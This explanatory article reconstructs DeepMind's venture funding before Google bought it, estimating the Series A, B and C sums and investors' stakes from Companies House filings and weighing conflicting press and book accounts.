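# DeepMind's funding before Google: Horizons Ventures, Scott Banister and the other early investors

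## The company, its backers and the conflicting accounts of their money

DeepMind Technologies is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google in January 2014. Before the sale, investors funded it through three rounds of venture capital, Series A, B and C. Its best-known early backer was Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's San Francisco firm. Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, also bought shares, as did the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Scott Banister and a number of people whom histories of the company seldom mention. The published accounts disagree about how much these investors paid, when they paid and what they got back.

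### A research company with nothing to sell

The fullest account of the founding is the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis. According to a summary of the book on TianPan.co (2026), Hassabis was a chess master at thirteen and a lead programmer in the games industry by seventeen. His own games studio, Elixir, spent five years on a very ambitious first game, released a much reduced version and closed in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg, a New Zealander who had tried to define superintelligence mathematically in his 2008 dissertation, *Machine Super Intelligence*. Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's younger brother, had no technical training. He had dropped out of Oxford, helped to start a telephone counselling service and worked as a consultant on social conflicts. Investors in 2010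 were therefore considering a founder whose company had failed, a theorist and an organiser from outside the field.

They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn to do almost any intellectual task instead of one narrow job. They combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Hassabis had no product in mind that might repay investors, according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter article that draws on Mallaby's book, and one prominent researcher told him the idea was "just nonsense". Hassabis later told Fortune that in 2010 "nobody was talking about AI". The fundraising supports his account. David Gammon, an angel investor (someone who puts personal money into young companies), said he was ready to invest but wanted his wife and three sons to approve. Hassabis and Suleyman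 went to his home and pitched to the family, including the youngest boy, and the family voted yes. Hassabis told Mallaby that he could not have started the company without Gammon, and that he found pitching to the family absurd for a serious scientist.

DeepMind stayed obscure even after it began to receive investment. When Google bought it, its website was still a single page. TechCrunch's report on the sale quoted the page, which described the company as building general-purpose learning algorithms for simulations, e-commerce and games. The report also cited a 2012 remark by Larry Wasserman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Legg had explained the plan to him, and Wasserman thought it "sounded crazy" until he heard which famous billionaires had invested. The remark is useful because he made it before the sale, so it was not influenced by DeepMind's later success.

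DeepMind's funding was insecure even with famous shareholders. Blockworks reports that in 2013 Founders Fund withdrew a promised investment late in the Series C round, and that DeepMind came close to missing its payroll before Hassabis found a replacement. By then he was sick of fundraising. "I felt my brain was atrophying," he told Mallaby about his talks with investors.

### Horizons Ventures

Li Ka-shing made his fortune in property, ports, retail and telecommunications. *Li Ka-shing's Sentries*, a Forbes Asia profile (Chen, 2014), put it at $31 billion when he was 85. Solina Chau and Debbie Chang ran his technology investments, and Chau also heads the charitable Li Ka Shing Foundation. The two had been business partners since the 1980s or early 1990s, and both worked on the Beijing property development through which Chau came to know Li.

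Accounts differ on whose firm Horizons was. Chau wrote to Chen that she and Chang founded it in 2002 as a vehicle for their own investments, and that Li joined two years later through his foundation. According to the South China Morning Post's *Li Ka-shing's bet on the future is synthetic biology*, Li set up the firm himself in 2002. Chau's account deserves more weight because she was there and put it in writing.

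The profiles also differ on whose money was at risk. A Financial Times profile of February 2014, which the language-learning site Kekenet reposted as *李嘉诚帮助过的那些初创企业 全球孵化器* (2014), cites a person familiar with Horizons who said that it was not a fund, that Li paid for every investment personally, and that an investment passed to the foundation only once it was heading for commercial success. According to the South China Morning Post, the foundation bears the risk as well as receiving the returns. Chau declined to tell Chen how much of the $350 million that Horizons had invested by early 2014 came from Li. "Li Ka-shing's money" is a fair but imprecise shorthand for what went into DeepMind, and it suggests that Li had a larger role in choosing companies than he did. Chau said Li took no part in the daily work of review and selection, and a spokeswoman said that Chau and Chang worked together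 on every deal.

By 2013 few venture investors could match Horizons' record. It bought into Skype in 2005, before eBay acquired the company. It put $60 million into Facebook in late 2007 and another $60 million in early 2008, and according to the Financial Times that stake had returned at least five times its cost when Facebook went public in 2012. It also backed Spotify and Siri, the voice software that Apple bought. For a company in DeepMind's position, the firm's reputation could matter as much as its money. A banker who had worked with Horizons told the newspaper that young companies wanted such a backer because other investors would then do less checking of their own.

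DeepMind was an unusual investment for Horizons, since most of the firm's 56 holdings were in the United States or Israel, but Chen lists artificial intelligence among the firm's main interests from 2010 onwards. Horizons was also investing much faster by 2013, when the investor database CB Insights counts 22 disclosed deals, up 450% from four in 2010. DeepMind would therefore have been one of only a few new investments if Horizons backed it in early 2011, but one of many if it did so in 2013.

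### Scott Banister

Banister was an individual investor who used his own money. His profile on the start-up site Vator, *Scott Banister*, credits him with inventing early tools for advertising on search engines in 1995 and describes him as an initial investor in PayPal and a member of its board. In 2000 he co-founded IronPort, which made spam-filtering systems, and he was its chief technology officer until Cisco bought it for $830 million in 2007. The profile reads like a promotional biography, so its larger claims about who invented what need some caution. CompassList's *Scott Banister* supports the IronPort story and calls him a prolific angel investor in more than 100 companies, including SpaceX and Uber.

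Banister had ties through PayPal to other DeepMind shareholders. Its co-founders included Thiel and Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner who sat on DeepMind's board. Old colleagues may plausibly have introduced Banister to DeepMind, but these ties don't prove it, since an angel investor with a hundred investments hears about companies in many ways.

### How to read the money from the filings

A private company in the UK does not have to announce how much money it raises, but it must report each issue of new shares, called an allotment, to Companies House, the public register of companies. The company files the date of the allotment and a statement of capital, which gives the new total of shares. Section 856 of the *Companies Act 2006*, as it stood in 2011, also required a statement of capital in the annual return. The statement had to give the number of shares and their total nominal value.

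The nominal value of a share is its face value, which is unrelated to the price an investor pays. DeepMind's shares had a nominal value of £0.0001 each. If a statement of capital gave a total nominal value of £1,058.24, dividing that by £0.0001 would give about 10.58 million shares. Rounding the total to the nearest penny would hardly affect the result, since a penny is the nominal value of only 100 shares. The total would not show how much money the company had received.

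The size of a funding round is the number of new shares multiplied by the price of each. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack and which their owners can convert into ordinary shares. A company sets out those rights in its articles of association, also a public document, and DeepMind's include an original purchase price for each class of preferred share. In a hypothetical round, 500,000 new preferred shares at £4 each would raise £2 million.

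Companies House lists eleven allotments from 22 December 2010 to 2 December 2013, while the histories describe three rounds, so a reader has to work out which allotments belong together and which had nothing to do with a round, such as shares for staff. The same list shows that DeepMind sub-divided its shares on 22 December 2010, the date of the earliest of those allotments. A sub-division increases the number of shares without raising money. When one holder sells existing shares to another, the company receives none of the money and reports no allotment.

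Companies House holds DeepMind's annual returns made up to 23 September in 2011, 2012 and 2013, each with a full list of shareholders. From these a reader can rebuild the cap table, the list of who owns how many shares in a company, on those three dates. If an investor is missing from one return but listed in the next, they acquired their shares between the two dates, and the allotments in that period narrow down when. The returns don't cover the shares DeepMind issued on 2 December 2013, after the last return before the sale.

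Nosek became a director on 23 February 2011, according to the list of officers at Companies House, two days before an allotment of shares. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, joined the board on 23 December 2011, five days before another. Investors often ask for a board seat when they buy in, so these appointments may be linked to the allotments. The timing does not prove it, since Legg and Suleyman became directors on the same day as Tallinn. The annual accounts are of limited help because DeepMind filed the brief kind open to small companies. It also moved its year-end from September to December in 2012, so one set covers fifteen months.

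### Four kinds of account

Most people learn this history from databases and online encyclopedias. These make dates, investors and deals from thousands of companies searchable, and they preserve names that a newspaper would cut, but they are weak on where a fact came from. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* records an investment of undisclosed size by Founders Fund and Horizons on 1 February 2011, a day for which Companies House lists no allotment. VCBeast names only Horizons and Atomico, a London venture firm, as backers, omitting Founders Fund. Even a careful total can mislead. CB Insights lists Horizons as taking part in 57 deals worth $438 million since 2009, whereas by Chen's count Horizons itself had invested $350 million. The larger figure probably includes other investors' money in the same rounds.

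Reporters writing from 2014 to 2016 could telephone people who had just signed the papers, and Google confirmed the purchase to them, though not the price. But news outlets also copied one another in a hurry. The trade site MrWeb dated DeepMind's founding to 2011, a year late, and cited Forbes for a failed attempt by Google to buy the company in 2012. Timelines Wiki cites Forbes for a failed attempt by Facebook in the same year, so at least one of them misread the magazine. The best press reports used the register, as Business Insider did for an article on DeepMind's shareholders that Pulse Nigeria carried as *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

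Mallaby had access that no reporter had in 2014. He interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and conducted hundreds of other interviews with colleagues, rivals and critics. Only his book explains why investors said yes or no. That explanation had to come from interviews, because a share register doesn't record an investor's broken promise. Hassabis, his main source, was a party to every deal, which is a good reason to trust the book on what the fundraising was like. But he was recalling sums and dates from more than a decade earlier, so there is also good reason to check its numbers.

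The filings are the best evidence for those numbers because DeepMind was legally required to make them, did so within weeks or months of the events, and wasn't using them to promote a particular story. They don't explain motives, and they name only the legal owner of a share, so when that owner is a holding company, they may not identify the person behind it.

### Where the accounts part

The accounts differ on the total raised. Databases often give no amount for the early money, while Mallaby's figures run from $2.3 million in December 2010 to the $65 million that Hassabis hoped to raise in the Series C. The accounts also disagree on when Horizons first invested. Timelines Wiki lists it with Founders Fund at the start of 2011, but Blockworks, following Mallaby, names Founders Fund alone as the source of the first $2.3 million.

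According to Mallaby, that first investment bought nearly half of the company, while the annual return that Business Insider used shows Founders Fund holding a little over a quarter by the time of the sale. Both could be true, since new shares dilute old ones. Press reports from 2014 contain no figures for the stakes of Horizons and Banister, though Horizons is described as "major". Reports of the price Google paid range from $400 million to $650 million. Even a firm price would not settle what each investor received, which also depends on the final cap table, any special rights of the preferred shares, and any fees, taxes and held-back sums deducted from the investor's share of the price.

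## How much each round raised, and when

DeepMind's three rounds raised about $51 million, or roughly £33 million. The Series A and Series B sums come from filed share numbers and prices, and they agree fairly well with the company's accounts. The Series C sum is less certain because the share price has to be inferred from what Elon Musk reportedly paid, and because an allotment in December 2013 would add about $24 million if investors bought those shares at the same price.

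Jaan Tallinn, who took part in the funding, confirms that there were three separate rounds. In a comment in the online discussion *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he did not invest in Series A and that his investment fund bought shares in Series B and Series C. The eleven share allotments fit this division. After a preliminary allotment on 22 December 2010, DeepMind made one in February 2011, five between late December 2011 and mid-March 2012, and four in 2013.

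### Series A: February 2011

DeepMind issued 2,996,998 preferred shares on 25 February 2011, at an original purchase price of £0.5714.

2,996,998 × £0.5714 = £1,712,485

At that month's exchange rate of about $1.61 to the pound, the round was worth roughly $2.8 million. Mallaby reports that Founders Fund invested $2.3 million in December 2010. The difference of nearly half a million dollars could have come from other investors in the same round. The dates are also compatible if Founders Fund agreed to invest in December and received its shares in February. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* supports that order. DeepMind filed new articles of association on 8 March 2011, the same day it reported the February allotment, and a company has to define a class of preferred shares before it can issue any. The shares of December 2010 were therefore probably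 ordinary ones for the founders and their earliest supporters. The Series A sum excludes whatever those supporters paid, which is unlikely to have been large.

Mallaby also writes that the $2.3 million bought nearly half of the company. The later filings imply that DeepMind had about 6.38 million shares after the February allotment, so the Series A shares were 47% of the total. "Nearly half" is therefore accurate for the whole round, but at the filed price, $2.3 million alone would have bought closer to 39%. If every share is valued at £0.5714, the whole company was worth about £3.6 million.

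### Series B: December 2011 to March 2012

DeepMind issued no more shares for ten months, then made five allotments in eleven weeks. The rise in total nominal value after each allotment gives the number of new shares. The original purchase price for Series B was £3.5237 per share.

| Date of allotment | Total nominal value (filed) | New shares (calculated) | Sum at £3.5237 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
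| 28 December 2011 | £906.43 | about 2,680,500 | £9.45 million |
| 31 January 2012 | £929.31 | about 228,800 | £0.81 million |
| 1 February 2012 | £931.12 | about 18,100 | £0.06 million |
| 24 February 2012 | £1,044.12 | about 1,130,000 | £3.98 million |
| 12 March 2012 | £1,058.24 | about 141,200 | £0.50 million |

The five allotments come to 4,198,594 new shares.

4,198,594 × £3.5237 = £14,794,586

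That was about $23 million at the time. More than 90% of it came from the allotments of 28 December and 24 February. The other three may have been for smaller investors who signed later. DeepMind was slow to report some of these shares. It filed the March allotment on 22 May 2012, more than two months afterwards, so the filing date doesn't show when the round ended.

The price per share had risen just over sixfold since February 2011. At £3.5237 a share, the company was worth about £37 million, ten times its value after Series A, although it still had no product to sell. Investors in the second round put in nearly nine times as much as those in the first but received a smaller stake, about 40%.

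This calculation assumes that DeepMind sold every new share at the full price, whereas companies often issue some to staff for very little. The accounts offer a check. At the end of 2012 DeepMind had £13,735,999 in cash, after a loss of £2,007,323. Adding the loss back to the cash gives the approximate amount that had come in:

£13,735,999 + £2,007,323 = £15,743,322

Subtracting the £1,712,485 raised in Series A leaves £14,030,837 for Series B, about £760,000 less than the calculated sum. Spending on computers, office equipment and an office deposit could account for some or all of the difference, because it uses up cash without immediately appearing as a loss. If the loss covers only the fifteen months to December 2012, the first year's spending would also explain part of the gap. Even if the whole difference came from shares that DeepMind gave away, they would number about 217,000, or 5%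 of the round. Series B therefore raised at least about £14 million, and probably close to £14.8 million.

### The $12 million claim

Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's history, gives a much smaller figure. Its writer drew on a documentary and a biography of Hassabis, evidently Mallaby's, and calls the findings mainly gossip. According to the article, DeepMind had completed only its Series B and raised just $12 million in total by the time it bid against Google, Microsoft and Baidu in a 2012 auction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was selling a company made up of little more than himself and two of his students. DeepMind offered $10 million, which Huxiu describes as staking almost everything it had, and Google won with $44 million.

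DeepMind must have raised more than $12 million by the end of 2012, because its accounts show cash worth about $22 million and it had no product to earn the difference. At the share prices in its filings, Series A and Series B had raised £16.5 million, or about $26 million. A bid of $10 million was bold, but it would have used less than half of DeepMind's cash.

The origin of the error is uncertain. The running total was about £12.0 million after the allotment of 1 February 2012, so someone may have remembered a sum from partway through Series B and put it in the wrong currency. That would require two mistakes, and the match could easily be a coincidence.

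The same cash balance casts doubt on Mallaby's story that DeepMind nearly missed its payroll in 2013 after Founders Fund withdrew. The company began that year with £13.7 million, and its loss over the previous fifteen months averaged no more than about £134,000 a month. Even if its monthly loss had risen to five times that in January 2013, the money would have lasted until the autumn of 2014 without Series C. Founders Fund may well have backed out, which would have been alarming for a company that planned to hire quickly. But the danger to the payroll was probably smaller than Hassabis remembered, or came in an earlier year.

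### Series C: 2013

Companies House lists four share allotments for 2013, on 28 March, 16 April, 14 June and 2 December. The statement of capital after the June allotment gives a total nominal value of £1,309.1576, or 13,091,576 shares, so DeepMind had issued about 2.51 million new shares since the end of Series B. The December allotment raised the total nominal value to £1,550.62, adding another 2.41 million shares.

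Huxiu puts the Series C at $25 million, more than half of it from Solina Chau on behalf of Li Ka-shing. According to Mallaby, Hassabis had hoped for $65 million. Without the original purchase price from the filings, the best way to check the $25 million figure is to work out a price from individual holdings and use it to calculate the total raised.

Musk held 505,051 shares, and Huxiu reports that he invested $5 million. Dividing the money by the shares gives $9.90 each. Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist at University College London, held 5,051 shares, which would have cost him $50,000 at that price. Both numbers are exactly what an investor would receive for a round sum at $9.90, once the last fraction of a share is rounded up:

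$5,000,000 ÷ $9.90 = 505,050.5

$50,000 ÷ $9.90 = 5,050.5

The two holdings almost certainly came from the same round at the same price, but they don't show what that price was. At $4.95 a share, the two men would have paid $2.5 million and $25,000, which are also round sums. Musk's reported $5 million investment points to $9.90. Round sums also don't show whether the price was in dollars or pounds. At £9.90 a share, Musk would have paid £5 million, and the shares issued by June would have raised £24.8 million. Dollars are more likely because Huxiu gives Musk's investment and the whole round in US dollars.

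Multiplying the new shares by the calculated price gives a third check:

2.51 million × $9.90 = about $24.8 million

This is very close to the reported $25 million, and it does not depend on Dayan's holding or on the reported size of the round. Musk seems to have invested in Series C, although Huxiu mentions his $5 million before it comes to that round. At the Series B price, $5 million would have bought about 900,000 shares, far more than he had. A price of $9.90 would be about 1.8 times the Series B price in dollars and would value the company at about $130 million in June 2013.

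### Shares that investors may not have bought

The founders' holdings also grew in 2013, so investors did not necessarily buy every new share. Founders rarely pay a round's full price for extra shares. A company may grant them more because each round dilutes their stake and investors want them to have a strong reason to stay. DeepMind had sold a lot of itself early, and in February 2011 the shares outside Series A made up 53% of the company. The founders held only some of those shares, and other early holders had the rest. If DeepMind had sold every later share to investors, that 53% would have fallen to 32% after Series B and to 26% by June 2013.

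How much investors had paid for Series C by June depends on how and when the founders got their additional shares. At $9.90 each, the reported $25 million would buy about 2,525,000 shares. DeepMind issued slightly fewer from March to June, worth about $24.8 million at that price. If some of those shares went to the founders, investors paid less than $24.8 million by June, and either the reported total is a little high or some of the money arrived in December. If the founders received their new shares in December, or acquired existing shares from other holders, investors could have paid the full $24.8 million by June.

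The allotment of 2 December is the largest uncertainty in the calculation. It was almost as big as the year's three earlier allotments combined, and it came less than two months before the sale to Google. At $9.90 a share, it would have raised $23.9 million and nearly doubled the round. Venture investors often pay in stages, so a second instalment about as large as the first would not be unusual, and it would have brought Series C closer to the $65 million that Hassabis wanted.

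Still, most of these shares more likely went to the founders and staff. The earlier allotments already account for the reported $25 million, and Huxiu's history mentions no further investment of similar size. DeepMind also filed shareholder resolutions on 16 December and, three days later, a notice that it had changed the rights attached to some shares. A company might do this to reorganise its shares before a sale, although new investors can also insist on such changes.

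DeepMind's share allotment forms and its accounts to 31 December 2013 could settle the matter. The form has spaces for the class of the new shares and the amount paid on each. The accounts cover the whole of Series C and end before the sale to Google, so another $24 million from investors would show clearly on the balance sheet.

### The total, and the figure of £50 million

Leaving out the December shares, the three rounds add up as follows:

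$2.8 million + $23.2 million + $24.8 million = $50.8 million

The total in pounds is £32.6 million (£1.7 million plus £14.8 million plus £16.1 million), with Series C converted at about $1.54 to the pound. The conversions are approximate because the exchange rate moved between allotments, but any reasonable choice of rates gives a total near $51 million.

A figure of £50 million also circulates, but its original source is unclear. That was more than $75 million at the time, about 50% more than the filings readily support. The simplest explanation is that someone put a pound sign in front of a correct total of about $50 million, which would be an easy mistake to make with a British company whose investors mostly thought in dollars.

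The larger sum could plausibly be right if investors bought all 2.41 million shares in the December allotment at $9.90. DeepMind would then have received about £14.6 million more, bringing its total to about £47 million, which a journalist could fairly round to £50 million. The currency mistake remains the likelier explanation as long as the December shares look like an issue to insiders, but proof of their price could change that.

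Money from other sources probably doesn't fill the gap. DeepMind registered its first mortgage or charge in July 2012. A charge gives a creditor a claim on a company's property, so it can be a sign of a loan, but DeepMind had millions of pounds in the bank and little need to borrow. It changed its registered office about two weeks later, so the charge may have secured the rent on new premises. Grants and tax credits would not show up as allotments, but they would be income and not part of a funding round.

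| Round | Dates of allotment (filed) | New shares | Price per share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 25 February 2011 | 2,996,998 (filed) | £0.5714 (filed) | £1.7 million (calculated) |
| Series B | 28 December 2011 to 12 March 2012 | 4,198,594 (calculated from filed totals) | £3.5237 (filed) | £14.8 million (calculated) |
| Series C, to June | 28 March, 16 April and 14 June 2013 | about 2.51 million (calculated from filed totals) | $9.90 (calculated) | $24.8 million (calculated); $25 million for the whole round (reported) |
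| December 2013 shares | 2 December 2013 | about 2.41 million (calculated from filed totals) | Unknown | Unknown; $23.9 million if investors paid $9.90 (calculated) |
| Total without the December shares | February 2011 to June 2013 | about 9.70 million (calculated) | | about $51 million, or £33 million (calculated) |

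## When Horizons, Banister and the others invested, and what they held

DeepMind had 16,406,358 shares at the time of the sale, according to the annual return that Business Insider analysed for an article in Pulse Nigeria. Founders Fund was the largest single shareholder, and DeepMind's three founders together owned just under a third of the shares.

| Holder | Shares (filed unless marked) | Share of the company (calculated unless marked) | When they bought |
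|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | Series A, and probably Series B |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | Founder |
| Deakin Enterprises Limited | 1,223,421 | 7.5% | Unknown |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | Founder |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | Founder |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | Probably Series C |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | about 164,000 (calculated) | about 1% (reported) | Series B and Series C |
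| The Duke Endowment | 90,267 | 0.6% | Probably Series B |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | Probably Series A |
| Peter Dayan | 5,051 | 0.03% | Probably Series C |
| All other holders | about 4,875,000 (calculated) | 29.7% | Various |

The total is about 900,000 shares higher than the 15.5 million after the allotment of 2 December 2013. DeepMind probably issued the extra shares to staff who exercised their options when Google bought the company. If so, those shares reduced the other shareholders' percentages only at the time of the sale. Founders Fund held 29.0% of the December total.

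Thiel's Founders Fund owned more shares than any one founder but fewer than the three combined, who had 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7%. The headline of the Pulse Nigeria article is easy to misread on this point. Only about 3.39 million shares existed outside Series A in February 2011, so the founders must have acquired at least 1.65 million more before the sale. This strengthens the case that the large allotment of December 2013 went mostly to insiders. It also means that Founders Fund may well have owned more than all three founders combined until then.

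### Did Horizons invest in 2011 or 2013?

Horizons was a shareholder by the time of the sale. Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014) named it as an investor, with Founders Fund and Tallinn, two days after Google confirmed the purchase. Sources disagree on when it invested. Timelines Wiki, citing the investor database Crunchbase, dates the investments by Horizons and Founders Fund to 1 February 2011. Huxiu, summarising the Hassabis biography, reports that Solina Chau invested $13.6 million on Li Ka-shing's behalf in the 2013 Series C.

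The database date has some value as evidence, because databases often enter the first of a month when only the month is known, and February 2011 is the right month for Series A. But a database with a single entry for a company's early funding may list every known investor under it, regardless of when each one invested. The year could also be wrong, since DeepMind allotted shares on 1 February 2012, but that allotment was worth only about £64,000, so it is unlikely to be the one Crunchbase lists.

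A better test is how much room Series A had for Horizons. The second-largest holding in the round was 639,259 shares, which cost about £365,000. Everyone outside the two largest holdings paid about £319,000 between them, so the largest holding must have been about 1.8 million shares, at a cost of roughly £1.03 million. In dollars, the round divides up like this:

- largest holding: about $1.66 million
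- second-largest holding: about $0.59 million
- all the others together: about $0.51 million

Mallaby's figure for Founders Fund is $2.3 million. The largest holding is much smaller than that, but the two largest total about $2.24 million. Founders Fund therefore probably owned both, perhaps through two partnerships, as venture firms often do. The annual return made up to 23 September 2011 lists the owner of each holding and would show whether it did.

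If Founders Fund did own both, Horizons and the other small investors in Series A can together have paid no more than about half a million dollars. Hassabis's recollection is also evidence against a joint investment. Pulse Nigeria quotes him as calling Thiel DeepMind's first "major" investor, and he described at length how he persuaded Thiel to back a company in London. Horizons may still have taken a small early stake, but none of the accounts gives a sum for it.

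The evidence for 2013 is more specific. It includes a named person, an amount and a round, and the amount fits the other facts known about that round. At $9.90 a share, $13.6 million would buy about 1.37 million shares, which is 8.4% of the company at the sale and more than half of the shares DeepMind issued from March to June 2013. Chau, who supplied 54% of the money, is the obvious candidate for the investor who replaced Founders Fund when it withdrew.

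Board appointments offer weaker support. The list of officers linked from Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* shows that Bart Swanson became a director on 11 June 2013, three days before a share allotment. Nosek and Tallinn had also joined the board shortly before allotments in the earlier rounds. A new investor with more than half of the round would normally expect a seat, so Horizons could have chosen Swanson. But his tie to the firm is unconfirmed, and the register does not record who nominated a director. Tallinn also had a seat with a stake of only about 1%, so a seat does not necessarily indicate a large stake.

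2013 is a much more likely date for Horizons' main investment, and probably for its first too. A shareholder with well over a million shares who first appears in the September 2013 annual return would closely fit Chau's investment.

### Deakin Enterprises

One large shareholder, Deakin Enterprises Limited, does not appear in the published histories. It held 1,223,421 shares, more than either Suleyman or Legg. Deakin might have held these shares for Horizons. Li's stake should be one of the largest on the list, Deakin's holding is about the right size, and wealthy investors often hold shares through companies with uninformative names.

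However, at the Series C price Deakin's shares would have cost $12.1 million, which is $1.5 million, or about 150,000 shares, less than the $13.6 million Huxiu reported that Chau invested. Horizons could have held the other shares through a second company, or the $13.6 million could include something besides new shares, but either explanation adds an assumption to the case that Deakin was Horizons' company.

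It is also unclear whether Deakin bought in Series C. Unlike Musk's and Dayan's holdings, Deakin's doesn't correspond to a round sum at $9.90 a share. Deakin could have bought all its shares in Series B for about £4.3 million, since the allotment of 28 December 2011 was more than twice as large as its holding. It could also have bought some in each round. Deakin should stay on the cap table under its own name unless a document shows who owned it. If it was not Horizons' vehicle, Horizons' shares are among the 29.7% in the last row of the table.

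### What is known about Banister's investment

The claim that Banister invested is common, but there is little evidence for it. In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind* listed him as an investor, with a separate footnote, but gave no date, round or amount. (The same sentence listed both Peter Thiel and Founders Fund, which probably counts one investment twice.) The 2014 report in Daily Research News doesn't mention Banister, but that is only weak evidence that he didn't invest, because trade reporters had no reason to list every small shareholder.

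The amount Banister invested is not documented, so the filings can only set limits. If he bought in Series A and was not behind one of the two largest holdings, he was one of several investors who paid £319,000 in total for about 558,000 shares. Those shares made up 3.4% of the company at the sale, so in that case his own stake must have been smaller.

The round matters a great deal for an investor of his kind. An investment of $100,000 would have bought very different stakes:

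| Round | Shares for $100,000 (calculated) | Share of the company at the sale (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Series A | about 108,700 | 0.7% |
| Series B | about 18,100 | 0.1% |
| Series C | about 10,100 | 0.06% |

The Series B figure equals the whole allotment of 1 February 2012, so DeepMind may have issued those shares to one person who invested $100,000. That person could have been Banister or any other angel investor. Banister may also have invested through a trust or a fund, in which case a search for his surname in the shareholder lists would miss him. It is reasonable to accept that he was a shareholder, but to treat any figure for his stake as a guess unless a filing supports it.

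### Did Thiel hesitate?

According to Huxiu, Hassabis reached Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI that Thiel sponsored. Huxiu says Thiel did not believe in artificial general intelligence and probably invested because he liked bets that most people rejected. In 2012, a neural network built by Hinton and two students won a well-known image-recognition contest, and AI became fashionable. When DeepMind then sought more money, Huxiu says, Thiel hesitated, which disappointed Hassabis.

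The filings rule out any suggestion that Founders Fund stopped after its first investment. If it owned both of the largest Series A holdings, it began with about 2.44 million shares, or 38% of the company. Had it bought nothing more, it would have ended with 15%. Instead it had 27.4% at the sale, so it must have acquired about 2.05 million further shares:

4,490,487 − 2,438,700 = about 2,051,800

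Most of these shares probably came from Series B. Chau's $13.6 million and Musk's $5 million leave $6.4 million of the reported $25 million Series C, enough for about 646,000 shares. If Founders Fund bought all of them, it would still have needed about 1.4 million shares from Series B, costing about £5 million. If it bought none, it spent about £7.2 million on Series B. These sums would be too high if it bought shares from other holders or took part in the December 2013 allotment, and too low if the second Series A holding belonged to someone else.

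Series B closed in March 2012, months before the contest result that changed opinion about neural networks. Founders Fund could easily have put several times its original investment into DeepMind that winter and then lost enthusiasm in 2013, when the price was almost twice as high. Blockworks' report that the firm pulled out late in the Series C fits this well. Thiel's reported hesitation is therefore credible for the Series C, but not for the Series B.

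The size of the fund's stake could explain any reluctance to invest more at that point, even if the fund had no doubts about the research. If all of its extra shares came from Series B, it owned about 42% of DeepMind by March 2012, an unusually large stake in a company with no revenue. Many investors with that much would rather see a newcomer pay the higher price. Hassabis faced much the same problem either way, because a new investor would ask why the largest existing one was holding back.

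### Musk and the smaller shareholders

Musk came to DeepMind through Thiel, his former colleague at PayPal. Huxiu reports that Musk's main concern was AI safety and that he wanted such an important technology in responsible hands. It also reports that Hassabis described DeepMind to Musk as a new Manhattan Project, with Hassabis as its Oppenheimer. Musk held 3.1% of the company through the Elon Musk Revocable Trust, and Founders Fund held almost nine times as many shares.

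Tallinn said he had stayed out of Series A in reply to a claim that he and Thiel had funded DeepMind. He called the claim "moderately misleading" and put his fund's final stake at about 1%. The person who had made the claim agreed and rewrote it. One per cent was about 164,000 shares, which would have cost roughly $0.9 million if all were bought in Series B and $1.6 million if all were bought in Series C. The fund invested in both rounds, so the real cost was probably in between. *Google DeepMind* describes him as an early investor and an adviser, and he may have owed his place on the board more to his advice than to his money.

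Hinton's holding was tiny, but it can be dated with some confidence. At the Series A price his 13,126 shares come to almost exactly £7,500:

13,126 × £0.5714 = £7,500.20

As with Musk and Dayan, the number of shares suggests a round sum. Hinton therefore probably got his shares in early 2011, either for cash or in return for advice, and was a shareholder before most of the famous investors. Huxiu reports that he and Hassabis had overlapped briefly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2009, and that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, first heard of Hassabis from Hinton, who praised him highly. Hinton was working for Google by the time it bought DeepMind, so he had a small financial interest in his employer's purchase.

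The Duke Endowment, a charitable foundation in North Carolina, is a more surprising shareholder, with 90,267 shares. It more likely bought them in Series B than in Series C, because they would have cost about £318,000 in Series B, which was very nearly a round $500,000 at the exchange rate of the time. At the Series C price they would have cost about $894,000. Foundations usually invest in young companies through venture funds, and this one may have bought alongside a fund that already managed some of its money.

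### Who controlled the company

Under the Companies Act 2006, a company needs 75% of the votes to change its articles of association, so a shareholder with more than 25% can block a change. If each share carried one vote, Founders Fund could do this alone at the time of the sale, and so could the founders if they voted together. Neither group could pass an ordinary resolution alone, which takes more than half of the votes and is enough to remove a director. The founders' hold on the board must therefore have rested on agreements with the investors.

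DeepMind told Business Insider that "the founders always held a board majority". A simple count of the directors registered at Companies House doesn't support this.

| Period | Founders on the board | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February to 23 December 2011 | Hassabis | David Gammon, Luke Nosek |
| 23 December 2011 to 11 June 2013 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Luke Nosek, Jaan Tallinn |
| From 11 June 2013 to the sale | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Luke Nosek, Jaan Tallinn, Bart Swanson |

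The founders had a three-to-two majority on the board for about eighteen months, then exactly half the seats after Swanson joined. DeepMind's statement could still be true of that last period if its articles gave the founders extra votes, or if a founder chaired the board and could break a tie. The standard articles for British private companies give the chair a casting vote, but a company can remove it, and investors often ask for its removal.

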